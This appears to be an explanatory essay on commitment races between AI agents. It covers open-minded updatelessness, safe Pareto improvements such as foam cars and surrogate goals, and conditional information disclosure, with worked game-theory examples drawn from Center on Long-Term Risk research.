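Sufficiently capable agents might all find the same way to escape commitment races. Yudkowsky began developing his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other. He suggests being just as sceptical about commitment races. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle them well, but he isn't confident that people will build such agents. Under standard theories of rationality, an agent should respond optimally to whatever its opponent does, and an AI that starts out following this rule could join a race before it learns better.

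Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says he doesn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's answer from the Ultimatum game into a decision theory.

DiGiovanni distinguishes problems that more capable agents should be able to solve from those they might not. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Two programs can solve this if each commits to cooperating if and only if the other does. They already agree on the outcome they want and only have to make it safe to pursue. In Chicken, or when dividing computer time, the two sides disagree about which outcome to pursue.

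He also doubts that experience would lead every AI to the same bargaining method, since the best method depends on whom the AI bargains with. An AI that deals mostly with pushovers may learn to demand $9, while one that deals mostly with people who refuse unfair offers may learn to demand $5. Even two AIs that accept the same decision theory could model a situation differently or notice different evidence about each other.

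Soto argues that coordination may not get easier as agents become more capable. A program that gets good enough at the board game Go will beat a human, but improving doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Likewise, smarter bargainers can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. The analogy is imperfect because two Go players can't both win, while two bargainers can both avoid a war. Soto allows that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than the ability to cheat, but sees this as an extra assumption that needs support. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences will find it easy to coordinate without wasting potential gains.

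DiGiovanni is more hopeful and expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept an even division than a lopsided one. Kokotajlo adds that aggressive commitments become less attractive as more agents learn or inherit ways to resist them. Both still think the danger is serious enough to work on.

One way to reduce it is to build agents that accept more than one standard of fairness. In research listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications page, such agents cooperated significantly more, but there was a trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit. If Alice will accept either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she won't end up in conflict with Bob over the computer time. But if Bob knows this, he can insist on the Nash solution, and she gets 6 hours instead of 8.

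## Can an agent keep learning without giving up its bargaining position?

So far Alice has been unsure what kind of driver Bob is, but she has known all the possible kinds. Suppose instead that she has never thought of crazy drivers, who dare whatever her policy is. She takes Bob for a normal driver who predicts her perfectly, so she is certain that a policy of always daring would get her 0. Then she sees him dare, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. This is *awareness growth*, which means starting to consider a possibility that one's prior did not include.

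Ordinary updating can't help an agent who thinks of a new possibility, because it only moves probability among possibilities she already had in mind. She has to decide what to do with a plan she made before she thought of the new one.

### Revising the plan when new ideas arrive

*Open-minded updatelessness* compares two kinds of updateless agent. A *closed-minded* agent ignores new ideas and sticks to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had already thought of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that looks best from that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

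The dare makes Alice think of crazy drivers, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that Bob is one. If her revised prior makes crazy and normal drivers equally likely, always daring is worth −5 and yielding to a dare is worth −1, so she swerves. She swerves whenever her prior probability that Bob is crazy is above one in ten, the same cut-off as when she knew about both types all along.

Open-mindedness protects an agent from being stuck with a plan that leaves out something important. A closed-minded agent may be unable to follow its plan, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the planned action. A closed mind also doesn't always prevent exploitation. Suppose a responder in the Ultimatum game worries about losing deals and commits to accepting any offer above $2 out of $10. A proposer who foresees this will offer barely more than $2. If the responder later hears of Yudkowsky's rule,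 which rejects offers more often the more unfair they are and might have got it close to $5, it can't switch.

The trouble is that a normal Bob can foresee how Alice will react to a new idea. If he swerves, she never thinks of crazy drivers, and she dares. If he dares, the idea occurs to her and she gives way. So he dares in order to make her think of it. With a revised prior of one half, her payoffs are:

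| | Bob is normal | Bob is crazy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice keeps her original plan** | 0 | −10 |
| **Alice revises her plan** | −1 | −1 |

She would like the 0 from the first row and the −1 from the second, but she can't have both, because dares from a normal Bob and a crazy Bob look the same to her and give her the same idea. *Open-minded updatelessness* also describes an agent that revises its plan except where doing so would let someone exploit it. In this game, that agent always dares. The normal Bob can't exploit it, but its policy is worth −5 by its own revised prior, when it could have had −1.

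Randomising would narrow the conflict, as it did when Alice knew about both types. If she dares back slightly more than one time in ten, and Bob can predict that probability but not what she will do on a given occasion, a normal Bob does better to swerve. Against a crazy Bob, she loses about 1.9 on average. Randomising beats yielding as long as her revised prior probability of facing a crazy driver is below 10/19, or about 53 percent. Above that, her best policy is to yield, which a normal Bob can exploit.

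Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the version that follows the revised prior, even though it is sometimes exploitable. I find their case fairly strong for this example, because if Alice had known about crazy drivers from the start and had the same prior, she would have yielded too.

But Bob still has some control over which ideas reach Alice, and this matters because there is no settled method for choosing her revised prior. If she gives equal weight to every type of driver she has heard of, hearing about crazy drivers can raise their probability from zero to one half. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the ratios between her old probabilities, so if she thought normal drivers were three times as common as timid ones, she still should. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give crazy drivers, and whether she swerves depends on that number. She might do better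 to ask what could have produced a driver like that and how common such causes are.

An open-minded agent may also have reasons to stop revising its policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* notes that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

DiGiovanni has since suggested a broader version, in which the agent does what a wiser self would have wanted at the start. This wiser self has better principles and is aware of more possibilities. But the agent has to define "wiser" using the ideas it has now. Suppose Alice defines her wiser self as one with a longer list of possibilities and a better rule for giving each a probability. If she later decides that she shouldn't assign exact probabilities to some questions, her definition doesn't allow for that, and she is committed to a method she no longer accepts.

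### Making a clash less costly

Another approach, called a *safe Pareto improvement*, reduces the harm when the drivers misjudge each other, without either learning more about the other. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would otherwise have bargained.

Suppose Alice and Bob each send a program to drive for them, and they can use foam cars, in which a collision gives each owner a payoff of −2 instead of −10. Both tell their programs to treat the payoff from a foam collision as −10. The programs then face the same payoffs as before, so they should dare and swerve exactly when they would have in real cars. The only change is that the owners lose less if both dare. Each owner's instruction has to depend on the other giving the same one, or Bob could send a real car against Alice's foam one.

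In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer tell a similar story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. The countries tell the commissions to send only their leaders, without an army, and to consider a clash between leaders as bad as a war.

The argument needs two assumptions about the programs. First, they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions wouldn't change how they play. Second, they play the same way in *isomorphic* games, which differ only in their labels and in the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, also relies on the second assumption. That assumption would fail if, for example, a program drove more boldly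 merely because the car was made of foam.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which nobody has to pretend about the payoffs. Two players play a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. That gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and her nothing, and since swerving always pays her more, she would never normally do it. Before playing, they make a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they have written will determine what they do:

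| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one who dares, 3 for the other |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If at least one player writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays her a share of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

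The players don't have to agree on what would have happened without the agreement. Suppose each is sure that they would dare and the other would swerve. Each then expects 5, so neither will accept a coin toss over who dares, because the toss is worth only 3 on average. Both can accept the written version, because it still pays 5 to whoever turns out to be right.

This method doesn't work with the payoffs in Alice and Bob's game. Their payoffs add up to −1 unless they crash, and no outcome has a higher total, so neither driver can gain in those outcomes without the other losing. The rescaling therefore can't change the values 0 and −1 for either driver. A straight-line rescaling that keeps two values the same can't change any others, so the crash has to stay at −10. Alice and Bob need a less harmful substitute for the crash, like the foam cars, or money from outside. Sauerberg and Oesterheld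 show that if players can sell an outsider a bet on what they will write down, improvements exist in nearly every game where the total payoff isn't fixed.

### Surrogate goals

One agent can sometimes make such a change alone by adopting a *surrogate goal*. The agent comes to care about something it has no other reason to value, so that others will threaten that instead of what it really needs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

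For example, a racketeer demands 20 from a shop whose AI manager pays three times in four. When the manager refuses, he burns the shop down, which costs the owner 100 and the racketeer 2. On average, the owner loses 40 and the racketeer gains 14.5. Suppose the owner then makes the manager care slightly more about a worthless statue than about the shop. Smashing the statue costs the racketeer only 1, so he threatens that instead. If the manager still pays three times in four, the owner loses 15 on average and the racketeer gains 14.75. If the manager pays less often when the statue is threatened, the racketeer may go back to threatening the shop.

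### Why agents might refuse

The foam cars help only if the drivers keep treating a collision as a loss of 10. If they use the true loss of 2, daring has an expected payoff of −2*p* and swerving has one of −0.5 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other driver dares. Each should therefore dare unless *p* is above one in three. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each dares a third of the time and expects −0.67, compared with −0.53 in real cars, so the safer cars leave both worse off.

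Bob therefore has reason to ask whether Alice will drive more boldly if he accepts the foam cars. DiGiovanni describes two conditions Bob might impose. *Participation independence* requires Alice's demands to be the same as if he had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires them to be the same as if she had known in advance that he would refuse. An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. It might demand 60 percent of a resource whether or not its rival takes part, but have chosen that figure only because it expected the rival to take part. Researchers don't yet agree whether the second condition is necessary.

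Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that keep their original demands but propose a better outcome if those demands clash. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. If one side demands 50 percent and the other 80, the first gets the equivalent of at least 20 percent and the second at least 50. Neither gains by provoking a clash just to get this minimum, which is worth no more to it than giving in completely.

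These results assume that the agents commit at the same time, and that none expects a rival who stays out to bargain harder against those who take part. They also assume that each agent can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to prove. Alice may be able to show Bob what her program will do, but he also wants to know what she would have programmed it to do if foam cars didn't exist. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals might avoid this problem, since a rival could simply check that the goal had changed and that the owner had handed over all the decisions. But they arguably work only if the owner adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

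DiGiovanni raises these problems in the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda. He expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes to test whether current models recommend commitments of this kind, to study when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements, and to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research. He reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

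### Revealing a secret only to someone who can't exploit it

Sometimes an agent could avoid a conflict by learning a fact that its rival won't reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

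Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins 70 percent of the time if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, so it expects 60 or 20 from fighting. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 has a 25 percent chance of being strong, it does best to offer 20. A weak Country 2 accepts, but a strong one fights, and Country 1 then expects only 20. In that case, both would have preferred a peaceful split that gave Country 2 70 and Country 1 30.

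Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. If Country 1 then launched a surprise attack there, it would gain 5 and Country 2 would lose 30. If Country 1 attacked the wrong place, it would lose 10, so it would attack only if an inspection had revealed the weak point. A strong Country 2 would end up with 40 after such an attack, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. Country 1 then loses 10 because Country 2 can't trust it with what the inspectors would see.

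In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a device that reads the other's device before it reveals anything or acts. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device is committed to offering the agreed split and not attacking the weak point. Country 1 therefore learns where the weak point is but can't use that knowledge to attack. The sealed hardware for selling inventions instead deletes the secret if the deal fails.

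They prove that devices like these can support any achievable outcome, including efficient ones, in which every player expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their private information. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its private information. That restriction isn't needed here because players can withhold information but can't fake it.

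The theorem assumes that the devices are binding and can recognise one another, and that the players submit them independently and start from the same prior. The players can also coordinate using a shared random signal. In the simplest version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, so a harmless difference between two devices could start a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that test each other's behaviour. Each simulates the other to check whether it will reveal its information and keep to the agreement. To stop them from simulating each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*, and the shared signal makes them do so at the same time. This unconditional cooperation leaves them slightly exploitable. If the highest possible payoff is *u*, a player who cheats can gain at most *u*[(1 − *ε*)^−2 − 1], which is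 about 2 when *u* is 100 and *ε* is 1 percent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this. An agent that shows its code may also reveal the secret stored in it. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can read everything but report only what the devices allow. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which outcome to choose. A strong Country 2 would gain from any share above 60, and Country 1 from any split that leaves it more than 20, so they can still race to commit to different ways of dividing the gains.

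### Which facts are safe to learn early?

An agent might also learn some things freely and be careful only about the rest. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto suggests that agents may notice that certain kinds of ideas are usually safe to think about. If people saw a young AI about to make a naive commitment, they could teach it something they were already confident was safe, such as the idea of safe Pareto improvements.

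Alice can judge whether a fact is safe to learn by asking what Bob would do differently if he foresaw her learning it. He has no reason to change his driving because she has learned some chemistry or how to check a program's code for errors, but he has good reason to if she is about to find out whether he will dare. General knowledge about bargaining is harder to classify. If she reads that drivers in Bob's position usually dare, her estimate of the chance that he will dare may rise above 1 in 19, even though she has learned nothing about Bob himself.

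She could also use her experience with facts of the same kind to decide whether to learn a new one. Suppose these facts gain her 1 when they are safe and lose her 4 when they are harmful. Learning them benefits her on average if fewer than one in five are harmful. But this assumes she comes across them by chance. If Bob can choose which ones she sees, he will pick the harmful ones, and she can infer little about the next one from her past experience.

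Alice could use a filter to decide which messages reach her. A simple filter might block every message that mentions Bob's plans, but Bob could get past it by sending her a garage bill for removing his steering wheel. A copy of Alice could instead read each message first and pass on only the safe ones. The copy would understand what the bill implied, but if it withheld messages only when the news was bad, Alice could infer the bad news from not receiving a message.

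A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes that an open-minded agent should keep revising its plans by default. If it has a specific reason to think that doing so would be harmful, its own policy can tell it to stop, but assuming harm without such a reason would be arbitrary. This is sensible advice for an agent with no better guidance, but it doesn't protect Alice from dangers she hasn't thought of. Soto's objection to general rules also applies, since agents with different priors will disagree about which reasons to take seriously.

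Safe Pareto improvements are a good candidate for early teaching, because Alice can learn how they work without learning anything about what Bob will demand. They still don't pass her test completely, because if Bob expects her to drive more boldly once she knows about foam cars, he may refuse to use them or become bolder himself. Whoever teaches her about foam cars would also have to teach her to set her demands as if they didn't exist, and give Bob a way to check that she does.
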